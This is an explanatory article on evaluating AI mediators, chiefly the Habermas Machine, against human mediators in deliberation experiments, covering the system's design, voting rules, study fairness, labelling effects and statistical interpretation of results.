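# Evaluating AI mediators against human mediators in controlled deliberation studies

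## AI mediators, human mediators and the group statements they write

An AI mediator is a language-model system that takes in the views of people who disagree and proposes a text that all of them might accept. Researchers evaluate such a system by giving the same task to a human mediator and comparing the two. The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* and reported experiments with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom, most of whom were recruited through an online platform and paid to take part.

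One group of five considered whether voting should be compulsory. Each member rated their agreement with a position on the issue, then wrote a short opinion in private. (The study allowed five minutes and 10 to 200 words; opinions averaged 65 words.) The members then ranked four candidate statements based on the five opinions. The winning statement said compulsory voting might have benefits but was mainly against it. It also included a proposal that no member had made, that the government should spend money on non-coercive ways to raise turnout. The members wrote private criticisms of this statement and ranked a set of revised versions, which differed from it only in minor details. By the end, four of the five thought the government should not fine people for failing to vote. The fifth, who had stopped taking part by the time of the criticisms, still disagreed.

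This account of the round comes from *Habermas Machine*, a post on the forum LessWrong that draws on the study's supplement. In an ordinary round, the full system writes all four statements. The researchers altered this round so that four different versions of the system wrote one each, and a stripped-down version wrote the revised winner.

A deliberation round is one pass through the procedure on one question, from the private opinions to the final ratings. It takes about 15 minutes, and most groups did three in a session of roughly an hour. The critique round is the stage of a deliberation round when members criticise the first winning statement and the mediator revises it. A group statement is a short text meant to express what the members can jointly accept. It is a proposal rather than a summary, as the unprompted idea about turnout illustrates. Tessler and colleagues point out that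 a statement can set out a range of opinions, and that a member may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process without agreeing with everything in it.

### Caucus mediation, facilitation and disputes

In caucus mediation, the mediator hears each party privately before making a proposal to all of them. Tessler and colleagues take the term from dispute settlement, citing a 1987 article by C. W. Moore on private meetings that promote settlement. Privacy is supposed to help because open discussion has known faults: some people talk more than others, some take extreme positions to pull the group their way, and some say what their own side expects of them. A person who writes alone to a mediator has less reason to do any of this. But Tessler and colleagues concede that participants lose the non-verbal cues of a meeting and the chance to get to know one another.

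The Habermas Machine's private exchange with each member is more limited than a professional mediator's caucus. In a caucus, a human mediator can ask what a party really needs, or test an offer before making it openly. The machine receives one paragraph from each member and later one criticism, with no follow-up questions.

People use the word "mediation" for at least three jobs, and a system may be good at one and useless at the others. The first is writing a group statement, which means turning participants' opinions into a text that the group can accept or reject. The second is facilitating a live discussion by sharing out speaking time, keeping people on topic and calming them when tempers rise. The third is mediating a dispute, in which the parties have claims on each other. A landlord and a tenant who both want the deposit cannot simply agree to differ, because one of them is holding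 the money. If they reach an impasse, meaning that the dispute ends without agreement, both may be worse off. The five people who discussed compulsory voting would have received the same pay even if they had never agreed.

The Habermas Machine drafts group statements. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explicitly excludes managing a discussion in real time from what it means by AI mediation, and leaves that task to human moderators or other software. The machine also doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), the political theorist Nicolás Palomo Hernández criticises this narrow role, objecting that participants write and vote alone, never argue with one another, and do nothing beyond supplying opinions and evaluating texts. This description of the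 procedure is accurate. It is a serious objection to replacing a citizens' assembly (a body of randomly selected citizens who meet to discuss public questions) with the machine, but a much weaker one to giving such an assembly a drafting tool. The 2024 article itself recommends that any real use be part of a larger deliberative process.

The same article is less careful about distinguishing deliberation from disputes. Its list of possible uses includes contract agreement, conflict resolution and diplomatic negotiations, where the parties have claims on each other. But all of its experiments concerned questions of public policy or social opinion, and no participant stood to gain or lose anything from the content of the group statement.

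### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The machine consists of two language models and a voting rule. The researchers made both models by fine-tuning Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022 (training it further on examples of the task).

The larger model, which has 70 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), writes the statements. Its training examples paired the opinions of earlier groups with statements that participants had rated highly for quality. The examples came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions in total. According to the LessWrong post, training took three iterations, each with new participants, and kept only statements with an average quality rating above 5 on a seven-point scale.

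The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters and does not write at all. It is a personalised reward model: given the question, one member's opinion and one candidate statement, it produces a number, the reward, that stands for how much this member would agree with this statement. The researchers trained it on the rankings that real participants had made, after breaking each ranking down into pairs of the form "this person put statement s above statement t". They fitted these pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. If r(x, s) is the reward for statement s from a person with opinion x, then

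P(the person prefers s to t) = e^r(x, s) / (e^r(x, s) + e^r(x, t)).

Two statements with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, while a statement whose reward is one unit higher than its rival's has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The formula uses only differences between rewards for the same person, so the training gives no reason to think that a reward of 2 means the same for one member as for another. This is one reason to convert the rewards into rankings before combining them.

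To produce one statement for a group of five, the system goes through four steps.

1. The writing model reads the question and all five opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements, each independently of the others.
2. The reward model scores every candidate once for every member, which makes 80 scores.
3. The system sorts each member's 16 scores into a predicted ranking.
4. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the five predicted rankings and picks a winner. The other 15 candidates go no further.

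Members normally see four statements at each stage. The system repeats the whole sequence for each statement, so it produces 64 drafts in total. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes two levels of voting. Simulated members first choose among the 16 drafts for each statement, and the actual members then choose among the four resulting statements by the same rule.

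In the critique round, the writing model also receives the first winning statement and the members' criticisms of it, and the reward model receives each member's criticism along with their opinion. The rest of the procedure is the same as before. The members then say whether they prefer the first winning statement or the revised one.

Writing the candidate statements can be separated from choosing the winner. In *Habermolt* (2026), a later system, AI agents represent individual users and can submit their own candidate statements when they judge that an important position is missing. The Schulze method still picks the winner, but no central model writes all the candidates.

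### The vote among candidate statements

Suppose that a group has only three members, Asha, Ben and Carol, and that the writing model has drafted only three statements about compulsory voting. Statement A opposes fines and asks for voting to be made easier. Statement A* makes the same proposal in slightly different words. Statement B supports fines. The reward model predicts these (invented) rankings:

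| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | A | A* | B |
| Ben | A* | A | B |
| Carol | B | A | A* |

If only first places counted, A, A* and B would tie, even though two of the three members prefer either version of A to B. Without A*, A would have won by two to one, so the duplicate has split the vote of the people who liked the idea. A system that draws 16 drafts from one model on one set of opinions would have this problem constantly.

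The Schulze method compares statements in pairs instead of counting first places. Asha and Carol rank A above A*, so A wins that pair 2–1. Asha and Ben rank both A and A* above B, so each beats B 2–1. A wins the election because it beats both of its rivals. The duplicate, A*, doesn't hurt A, because the result between A and B is the same whether or not A* is on the list. Voting theorists call this property independence of clones, and Tessler and colleagues give it as their reason for choosing the Schulze method.

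Sometimes no statement beats all the others. For example, three of seven members might rank three statements X, Y, Z, while two rank them Y, Z, X and two rank them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y by 5–2, Y beats Z by 5–2, and Z beats X by 4–3, so the victories form a circle. The Schulze method resolves this by comparing chains of victories. A chain's strength is the number of winning votes in its narrowest victory. The chain from X through Y to Z has strength 5, while Z's direct win over X has strength 4, so X ranks above Z. X's direct win over Y also has strength 5, while the chain from Y through Z to X has strength 4, so X ranks above Y too and wins overall.

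Rankings also reduce the effect of exaggeration. The 2022 system that preceded the Habermas Machine combined predicted scores directly, and with that method a member may gain by overstating how much they dislike an option. In a ranking, a member can do no more than put the option last, however strongly they dislike it.

Chooi and colleagues criticise the voting rule on two grounds. First, independence of clones is guaranteed only when no voter ranks another statement between the copies. Drafts that are merely similar fall outside this guarantee, and a language model presumably produces mostly similar drafts. Second, the rule does not protect a minority against a united majority. Once Asha and Ben agree that A is better than B, B cannot win, however strongly Carol feels. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that produces 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If the voters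 see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, independence of clones ensures that the insult wins. Any protection for the minority therefore has to come from the drafts or the critique round.

### What a comparison with human mediators can establish

A high rating for a machine-written statement means little without a comparison, because participants might give 5 out of 7 to any courteous paragraph that touched on their concerns. If a human mediator reads the same opinions and writes for the same group, the ratings show how much better or worse the machine's statement is than a person's. The comparison also helps to separate the effect of the machine from that of the procedure. If human mediators do just as well, the high ratings are probably due to caucus mediation itself, and if the machine does better, something in its drafting or simulated vote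 has improved the result.

In the 2024 study, group members preferred the machine's statement in 56 per cent of comparisons and the human mediator's in 44 per cent. Tessler and colleagues take this to show that the task is challenging for people. Their main argument for the machine, however, is that it drafts within seconds, gives every member's predicted vote equal weight, and could in principle serve far larger groups. By that argument, the machine would only need to match human mediators. To show that it does, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a deficit they could tolerate and then rule out one that large. Failing to find a difference between the two mediators would not be enough.

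Which mediator is better also depends on the outcome being compared. Endorsement is how strongly a participant personally agrees with a statement, measured by a rating or by a choice between two texts. Convergence is whether participants' own positions on the issue are closer together after the deliberation than before. Endorsement can be high without convergence, because a group may strongly endorse a statement that expresses what its members already agreed on. Minority representation is the extent to which the statement draws on the opinions of the smaller side. In a group split four to one, a statement that restates the majority view can earn a high average rating and still leave out the fifth person's opinion.

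Disputes add two more outcomes, settlement and joint gain. Settlement is whether the parties reach an agreement. Joint gain is how much the agreement gives them together, compared with what they could have had. If the tenant cares mostly about the moving date and the landlord mostly about the money, trading one for the other leaves both better off than compromising on each. Two mediators could therefore settle the same number of cases while one regularly produced agreements with lower joint gain.

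## Choosing the human mediators and giving both sides equal conditions

Researchers comparing an AI mediator with human mediators first have to choose the humans. The easiest choice is a random member of the group. If the AI beats that person, it does better than the group could have done on its own, which matters if the realistic alternative is a volunteer from the group writing things up. But most people have never written a paragraph on behalf of a group of strangers who disagree, so beating one of them is weak evidence of skill at mediation.

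A trained novice has no background in mediation but has received instructions and perhaps some practice, like many people who chair residents' meetings or school boards. "Trained" can mean anything from a page of advice to weeks of coaching, so an AI's win over trained novices is hard to interpret without knowing how much training they had.

A professional mediator who is given five paragraphs and a text box, and can't question the parties, can use only part of their skill and may do little better than any good writer. So although professionals seem the obvious comparison when testing whether AI could replace them, an AI that won under these conditions would have shown only that it was better at the written task, which is a small part of the job.

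Researchers can also compare the machine with the best of several people. One way is to try out many mediators, keep those with the best record and test them on new groups, which is essential because the top scorers in any trial owe some of their success to luck. This shows whether some people are better than the machine. Another way is to have several people write for the same group and then select the best text by vote. This gives the human side the benefit of selection among drafts, which the Habermas Machine already has.

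An earlier experiment compared the machine's predecessor with participants rather than with human mediators. Bakker et al. (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Find Agreement Among Humans with Diverse Preferences*, found that people preferred the model's statements to the best human-written opinions more than 65 per cent of the time. Participants had written those opinions to argue their own case, not to speak for the group, so choosing the best opinion was not the same as choosing the best of several mediators' statements.

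The right comparison for an AI mediator depends on what it would replace. A council that employs facilitators wants to know how the AI compares with them, while for a website that collects thousands of opinions, the alternative is no mediator at all. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues suggest that a person and a machine could also work together, with a human facilitator editing the machine's drafts before showing them to the group. Any organisation with staff to spare would probably do this, but none of the 2024 experiments included such a pair.

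### The human-mediator experiment

For their comparison, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups, with six people planned for each. They picked one member of each group at random to be the mediator, and the others wrote opinions as usual. They trained the mediators to write effective group statements and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred, up to roughly half of base pay in total.

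Each group went through four deliberation rounds. In each round, members saw one statement from their human mediator and one from the machine, then rated and ranked both. There was no critique round.

This design has three strengths. The same people judged both statements, so a group that was easy to please would have helped both mediators. Choosing mediators at random kept the researchers from picking weak ones, even unintentionally. The bonus gave the human mediators the same goal as the machine, to write what the group would prefer. A mediator paid a flat fee might have aimed for a faithful summary instead and lost for that reason.

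The design can't represent skilled mediators. Tessler and colleagues call the human mediators "nonprofessional", and the LessWrong post *Habermas Machine* calls them untrained, pointing out that they came from the same pool as the participants. The two descriptions are largely compatible, because the mediators learned how to do this task for this study and nothing suggests that they had any other preparation. On the scale above, they fall between a random group member and a trained novice.

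The machine's lead of 56 per cent to 44 is also an average over about 75 mediators, some of whom may have been better than the machine. Each mediator wrote four statements for about five judges, and so received about 20 judgements. If a mediator and the machine were equally good, chance would often move the mediator's share of those judgements by 11 percentage points in either direction, and by more if members of a group tend to agree. Twenty judgements are therefore too few to show whether a mediator who did well was skilled or lucky. Researchers who wanted to assess the best human mediators would need fewer mediators, each working with many more groups.

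Showing both statements to everyone also means that if members change their positions on the issue, researchers cannot tell which statement caused the change. A paired design works for measuring endorsement, but comparing convergence requires separate groups, some with only a human mediator and some with only the machine.

### Sixteen drafts against one

The largest inequality between the two sides is probably the number of drafts. The human mediator and the machine each submitted one statement per round, but the machine picked its statement from 16 drafts by simulated vote, which gave it an advantage. Human writers also revise as they work, so the real ratio is less lopsided than 16 to one, but the human mediator had no model of the members' preferences to consult.

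Choosing from 16 drafts could give the machine a large advantage even if its drafts were no better than human drafts on average and varied just as much. If the selection step always found the draft that a particular member liked best, that member would prefer it to a single human draft 16 times out of 17, or 94 per cent of the time, because each of the 17 drafts would be equally likely to be the favourite.

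The real selection step is far from perfect, since it works from predictions and has to satisfy five people at once. Let ρ be the correlation, across drafts, between the score used for selection and one member's actual liking. If both are normally distributed, the highest of 16 scores lies on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the selected draft is therefore about 1.77ρ standard deviations better liked than an average one. For small values of ρ,

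P(the member prefers the machine's statement) ≈ Φ(1.77ρ / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and √2 is there because the human draft varies too. To get 56 per cent, ρ needs to be only about 0.12. Drafts by a single model on the same opinions tend to resemble one another, so their variation is probably smaller than this assumes. If it were half that of human drafts, ρ would have to be about 0.19, which is still a weak correlation.

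Under these invented conditions, a modest ability to choose among drafts would be enough to produce the machine's whole lead, though the calculation doesn't prove that the machine writes no better than a novice. The researchers' own tests also suggest that selection matters. Tessler and colleagues report in the essay that when they removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements that groups endorsed highly. Bakker et al. had already found that the earlier system did significantly better than a similar model without the final ranking step.

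Anyone asking whether language models write better compromises than people do has to consider whether the extra drafts are unfair. Someone deciding whether to use the Habermas Machine can ignore the issue, because the drafts come with the machine and cost almost nothing to generate.

The 2024 experiment compared one human draft with the best of several machine drafts. Adding two conditions, one machine draft and the best of several human drafts, would show how much of the machine's lead comes from writing and how much from choosing among drafts. If four people wrote for each group, 75 groups with four rounds each would need 1,200 human statements instead of 300, which is expensive but feasible.

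Both sides should use the same voting rule to choose a statement, but using the same reward model could introduce a new bias. *Habermas Machine* reports that the reward model was trained on rankings of machine-written statements, so it may predict reactions to human prose less accurately. It would be safer to have the members rank four single drafts from each side, apply the Schulze method to each set, and then compare the two winners. Members already rank four statements in the ordinary procedure, so this would roughly double their reading.

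### Training, time, group size and criticism

The machine had also been trained on the ratings and rankings of 2,473 earlier participants, while a human mediator who wrote four statements had little chance to learn from such feedback. This again favours the machine, but whether it is fair depends on the purpose of the comparison. Professional mediators also have experience, and nobody would expect them to set it aside.

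Researchers could narrow the gap by letting human mediators learn from the same material. Tessler and colleagues published their questions and the participants' ratings, so mediators could compare the statements that earlier groups liked best with the ones they disliked. Mediators could also practise by writing a statement based on an earlier group's opinions and then seeing how the winning statement handled the same disagreement.

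Time is harder to classify. The human mediators needed several minutes to write a statement and the machine needed seconds, so in one sense the humans had the advantage of more time. But reading five opinions of 65 words each, working out where they overlap and writing a hundred words is a lot to do in several minutes, especially for someone doing it for the first time. An extra half hour would probably help the human but not the machine, unless it used the time to write more drafts. A tight schedule therefore favours the machine even when the human gets more minutes.

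Equalising the time given to human and AI mediators would make little sense. A more informative experiment would give some human mediators five minutes, others half an hour and others a full day, and compare the machine with each group. If the machine's lead disappeared when humans had half an hour, its speed would not matter to an assembly that meets over several weekends, though it might matter a great deal to a group chatting online.

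Small groups, however, favour human mediators. In the essay, Tessler and colleagues describe human mediators as competitive with the machine in groups of up to five, but claim that a person could not combine 20, 100 or 1,000 opinions. This seems wrong for 20, since 20 opinions of 65 words make 1,300 words, which most people can read in five or six minutes. The claim is more plausible for 1,000 opinions, which would be as long as a short novel, although a team could divide up the reading. Nobody has measured the group size at which human mediators begin to fall behind, and the 2024 experiment could not have done so because its groups were all the same size.

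Neither mediator had a critique round, so the members compared two first attempts, and the omission favoured neither side. However, the machine's full procedure has not been tested against a human mediator with the same chance to revise. A person might use criticism better than the machine, by understanding the real concern behind a complaint, or worse, out of attachment to the original wording. Comparing the machine's revised statements from other parts of the study with the human mediators' unrevised ones would not resolve this, because the machine would have had an extra attempt.

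To include the critique round, researchers would have to assign each group to a single mediator for the whole round, because members' complaints about the machine's statement are of little use to a human who wrote a different one. An independent panel could then compare the two final statements, or groups could rate their own statement and the researchers could compare averages. Either method loses some of the precision gained by having the same people judge both texts.

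### Whether the members know who wrote what

In the ordinary procedure, participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements, but in the human-mediator experiment a person wrote half of them. Tessler and colleagues do not say in the article whether participants in that experiment knew who wrote each statement, knew only that one of the two came from a person, or knew nothing about the authors, so the effect of labelling on the 56 per cent figure is unknown.

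Labels showing which statement the machine wrote could bias the result in either direction. In the essay, Tessler and colleagues worry about algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a decision because a computer made it, even when the computer does better than people. If members knew which statement was the machine's and shared this aversion, the machine won despite its label, and its text was better than the result suggests. If members assumed that a computer is impartial, the label would have helped the machine.

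The political philosopher Joshua Cohen and his co-author Henrik Kugelberg raised this second possibility in a letter to *Science* in May 2025, which MINT Lab summarises in *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*. They argue that people may trust the machine because they think it is objective, and that they may think so because they misunderstand how much its behaviour depends on its designers' choices, such as how to rank statements and tune the models. They call for research into how such perceptions affect the outcome.

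The letter raises the causal question of whether people endorse a statement more, or move further towards it, when they believe it comes from a machine. It also raises the moral question of what an endorsement is worth if it rests on a mistake. Someone might accept the Habermas Machine's statement as neutral without knowing that it was selected using a particular voting rule, and that the designers had earlier considered a rule based only on the views of the most dissatisfied member. That rule could have picked a different statement from the same drafts. A human mediator makes such choices too, but members usually know that a person has opinions and can watch for them.

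The concern applies more to the rest of the 2024 study than to the human-mediator experiment. If the members of those 75 groups didn't know who wrote each statement, perceived objectivity can't explain why they preferred the machine's statements. In the main experiments, participants knew an algorithm was involved, and it wrote all the statements. Seeing it as objective could have made them endorse the statements more strongly or change their minds more readily, and those experiments had no unlabelled condition to rule this out.

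There is slight evidence that a general belief in the fairness of machines did not strongly affect the comparison with humans. Third-party raters, who had not been in the groups, found the machine's statements less likely than the human mediators' to express the writer's own opinion, but saw no significant difference in whether the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions fairly. A belief that machines are fair would presumably have improved the machine's ratings on both questions. This is only suggestive, because the raters may not have known which statements were the machine's, in which case the belief could not have affected their ratings. According to a commentary on the study in Communications of the ACM, the perceived neutrality of machine-written statements is both a strength and a risk.

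Research on other tasks does not settle whether an AI label makes a source seem more or less impartial. In one of the experiments in *For Me or Against Me*, participants received a decision from either an AI assistant or a human research assistant. They saw the AI as fairer, and those who saw the decision as fairer went on to perform better. The researchers tested whether perceived objectivity was part of the explanation. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, by contrast, participants discussed a conspiracy belief with a chatbot that some knew was an AI and others took for a human. On average, the AI label made the chatbot seem less neutral by about half a standard deviation.

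The same experiment offers some support for Cohen and Kugelberg at the level of individuals. Among participants who saw the AI label, those who generally believed that machines are objective also found the chatbot more neutral (a correlation of 0.51) and changed their beliefs more (0.33). These correlations may have other causes, such as a trusting personality, but they could mean that a label makes some members of a group more receptive and others less so, with little effect on the average. A study of mediation should therefore ask members beforehand how objective they think machines are.

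The effect of a label may also depend on what the researchers measure. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes a chatbot that compares a discussion with a list of expert arguments after two, five and eight minutes, picks a missing argument at random and asks whether the participants have considered it. The range of arguments grew even when participants knew that the bot was an AI. This finding may not carry over to whether people endorse a group statement, because endorsing a statement means accepting it as one's own, while people can take up an argument without trusting its source.

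Researchers could separate the effect of the labels from that of the text by showing both statements to some groups without labels and to others with truthful labels. The unlabelled groups would show which text people prefer, and the difference between the two sets of groups would show the effect of the labels. Unlike false labels, this would not require lying to anyone. Other groups could read a plain account of how the machine was trained and how it chooses a statement. If they endorsed it less than the groups who saw only the label, Cohen and Kugelberg would be right that misunderstanding had supported the endorsement. In the essay, Tessler and colleagues propose letting members see and correct the rankings that the machine predicts for them, which would be an even more direct test.

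Removing the labels may not hide who wrote each statement. Human mediators make typing errors, and their statements in the 2024 study were somewhat shorter. Members would also recognise the machine by its speed if they saw its statement before the human had finished. Researchers can correct spelling on both sides, delay the machine's text and ask members at the end to guess who wrote each statement. If the guesses are little better than chance, the blinding has worked. Real users would have to know they were dealing with a machine, so the labelled result matters as much as the blind one for a decision about deployment.

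### How persuasion researchers built a harder comparison

The most demanding recent comparison between people and language models concerns persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them of it. The researchers used more than one kind of human persuader. The last column of the table shows how far each kind moved opinion, in points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic.

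| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 returned) | 43 | About 16 paid hours, seven hours of practice | 9.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |

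The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points and beat every group, but their lead was 8.2 points over random online workers and only 4.6 over elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. A study with only the random workers would have found an AI advantage over "humans" almost twice as large as the one over the debaters. The mediators in the 2024 study most closely resemble the random workers, though nobody knows whether skill matters as much in writing group statements as in persuasion.

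Mediation researchers could copy the tournament used by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which 1,154 ordinary people competed over four rounds. The researchers invited roughly the best tenth to the main experiment and tested them again there. These people did about as well as the professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, though the comparison is rough because the two groups took part in different experiments. The canvassers cost £140 an hour and the tournament winners £24. For a narrow task such as writing a short text, people selected for their performance on that task may be tougher and cheaper opponents than people with the relevant job title.

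The experiment also gave the human persuaders strong incentives. In every group except the random workers, the best persuader received £1,000 and the next three received smaller prizes. The tournament winners and debaters could also earn up to about £15 per conversation, depending on how their effect compared with the AI's, and made £8 to £10 on average. The debaters chose the issues themselves.

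The coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten the debaters. They could talk to it, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they used 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. Better training for human mediators might likewise change the result less than expected.

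Holding the AI to human speed and length made a bigger difference. The debaters had written replies of about 54 words and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The interval is narrow enough to rule out a large difference in either direction, so the two performed about equally. The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it could fit into a conversation.

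A length limit would be a less severe test in mediation, because the Habermas Machine's statements were only about a fifth longer than the human ones. Its comparable advantage is the number of drafts it produces. Limiting it to one draft would be like limiting the persuasive AI to 92 seconds and 51 words, and might well have as large an effect. Both limits help explain an advantage, but nobody would impose them on a system in actual use.

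Hackenburg and colleagues also made 318 estimates for individual human persuaders, the highest of which was 4.0 points below the AI's average. This suggests that no one among the people tested outperformed the AI, which a comparison of averages alone could not show. The mediation study has no equivalent analysis, and the persuasion result can't be assumed to apply to mediation. A persuader pushes one person towards a fixed position over several exchanges, while the mediator in these experiments writes once for five people who want different things, and piling up claims might make a group statement worse.

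### Professional moderators and mediators

The existing comparisons with trained human moderators concern the running of discussions. Stanford's *Online Deliberation Platform* is a video service whose automated moderator manages a queue of speakers, keeps to a timed agenda and is meant to give everyone a fair share of the conversation. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) studied its use in a Japanese deliberative poll, which surveys a sample of citizens before and after they discuss an issue. The paper compared this poll with an earlier in-person one on a very similar topic that had human moderators. The platform did about as well by the participants' own ratings and other measures, and preliminary evidence suggested that women and men took part more equally.

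The researchers did not randomly assign people to a human or an automated moderator, and the two events differed in other ways. Meeting by video instead of in person could have helped or hurt, as could the makeup of the two groups. If the results were equal, a better medium might have made up for a worse moderator, or the reverse. In their essay, Tessler and colleagues cite this work as evidence that participants rate discussions with an "AI mediator" as highly as those with a human. But the platform does not write a group statement, so the result does not show whether a machine can draft one as well as a trained person.

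Some studies use the word "expert" for facilitators that are not human. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI facilitator which had developed its own rules beat three "expert facilitators" in 61.4 per cent of comparisons. Those experts were language models following instructions that the researchers had written by hand, and another language model judged the comparisons. The study then tested the new facilitator in live discussions among 154 groups of three people, again comparing it with the hand-written instructions. Both tests therefore compared two ways of instructing an AI and did not include a human facilitator.

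No published experiment appears to have asked professional mediators to compete with an AI mediator at writing group statements. The human mediators in studies of simulated disputes were crowdworkers. Researchers running an experiment with professionals would have to decide how much of their usual method to allow. They could let the professionals question each member privately for ten minutes, as in a real caucus, and give the AI mediator the same ten minutes. Today's language models can hold such a conversation, so they no longer need to be limited to a single paragraph from each member.

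## Measuring which statement participants endorse

Once a group has a statement from each mediator, researchers can ask its members whether they agree with each statement, how well argued it is, and which of the two they prefer. Tessler and colleagues asked all three, measuring endorsement with the question "do you personally agree with this statement?" on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Members rated the quality of each argument regardless of their own opinion. They also ranked the statements by how much they agreed with each, which amounts to choosing one when there are only two. The paired preference is the share of these choices that go to a given mediator's statement.

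The answers can point to different winners. Suppose that five people discuss whether to lower the voting age to 16. One mediator writes a careful case for doing so, starting with local elections. The other writes that schools should teach more about how politics works. Four members want to lower the age and the fifth does not. Their endorsement ratings (invented) are:

| Member | Case for 16 | Call for lessons | Prefers |
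|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | Case for 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | Case for 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | Case for 16 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | Case for 16 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | Call for lessons |
| Average | 5.0 | 5.2 | |

Four of the five members choose the case for 16 over the call for lessons, but the call for lessons has the higher average endorsement and nobody dislikes it. All five might rate the case for 16 higher on quality, even the member who rejects it, because the call for lessons doesn't answer the question. Researchers who picked their measure after seeing these ratings could truthfully report that either mediator won.

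Asking participants to choose between two statements removes differences in how they use a rating scale. One participant may never rate a statement above 5 while another gives 7 to any polite statement, but their choices count equally. However, a choice doesn't show how good the winning statement is, since participants may dislike both and still have to pick one. Average ratings keep that information but treat one person's 6 as equal to another's. In their essay on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues call it questionable to assume that one person's strength of preference can be weighed directly against another's.

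Studies need a separate question about quality because vague statements can easily win agreement. The scoring rubric in *Agora* (2026), a paper on teaching people to find consensus, separates quality from popular support for this reason. It gives the example "the wage should be fair", which many people may support but which is too ambiguous to score well. A detailed proposal with a clear stance may score well but win little support.

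Participants may also prefer a mediator that does not improve their results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three discussed how to divide money among charities, sometimes with a language model as facilitator. Participants clearly preferred having the facilitator, although it did not significantly increase consensus.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) finds that critics of the Habermas Machine repeatedly argue that participants must be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them. None of these questions covers that. A participant can agree strongly with a statement that reflects nothing he or she wrote. Researchers could check for this by asking participants to mark where their own point appears in the statement.

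### The size of the machine's lead

In the human-mediator experiment, participants chose the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, or in 14 of every 25 choices. They also scored the machine's statements better on the two rating scales.

| Measure | Result for the machine | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paired preference, simple count | 0.56 | |
| Paired preference, model estimate | 0.575 | 0.535 to 0.614 |
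| Endorsement, odds ratio | 1.36 | about 1.19 to 1.56 |
| Quality, odds ratio | 1.54 | about 1.31 to 1.80 |

The intervals for the odds ratios are calculated from Tessler and colleagues' standard errors. If the two mediators were equally good, chance would produce a difference as large as any of these less than once in a thousand experiments. So the lead is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest. By comparison, members preferred the machine's revised statements to its first ones in 64 to 68 per cent of choices.

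An odds ratio is harder to picture than a percentage. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 50 per cent chance means odds of 1. Suppose that half of the ratings for the human mediators' statements are "agree" or higher. Multiplying odds of 1 by 1.36 gives 1.36, and turning this back into a share gives

1.36 / (1 + 1.36) ≈ 0.58.

If 50 per cent of the ratings for the human mediators' statements were "agree" or higher, an odds ratio of 1.36 would put the figure for the machine's statements at about 58 per cent. For quality, the same calculation raises 50 per cent to about 61. The increase depends on the starting point, and an odds ratio of 1.36 raises 80 per cent only to 84 and 10 per cent to 13. It would therefore be wrong to say that the machine's statements were 36 per cent more popular.

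Psychologists often express such differences in standard deviations, and a common conversion gives about 0.17 for endorsement and 0.24 for quality, both small by the usual conventions. The machine's advantage looks larger on quality than on endorsement, but the intervals overlap too much to be confident that it is. A larger advantage on quality would make sense if the machine wrote better prose than the human mediators but found only slightly better compromises.

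### Why the ratings are not independent

Excluding the mediators, about 364 people judged the statements in four rounds each, making roughly 1,450 choices. If these choices had been independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would have been about 2.5 percentage points either side of the result.

Treating every choice as separate evidence would make the result look more certain than it is, because all five members of a group read the same two statements. If their mediator misunderstands the question, all five may prefer the machine's statement for the same reason. A mediator who writes badly does so in all four rounds, so one person's lack of skill can add up to 20 choices in the machine's favour. Individual members also have habits, such as always preferring the more formal text, which affect their choices in every round.

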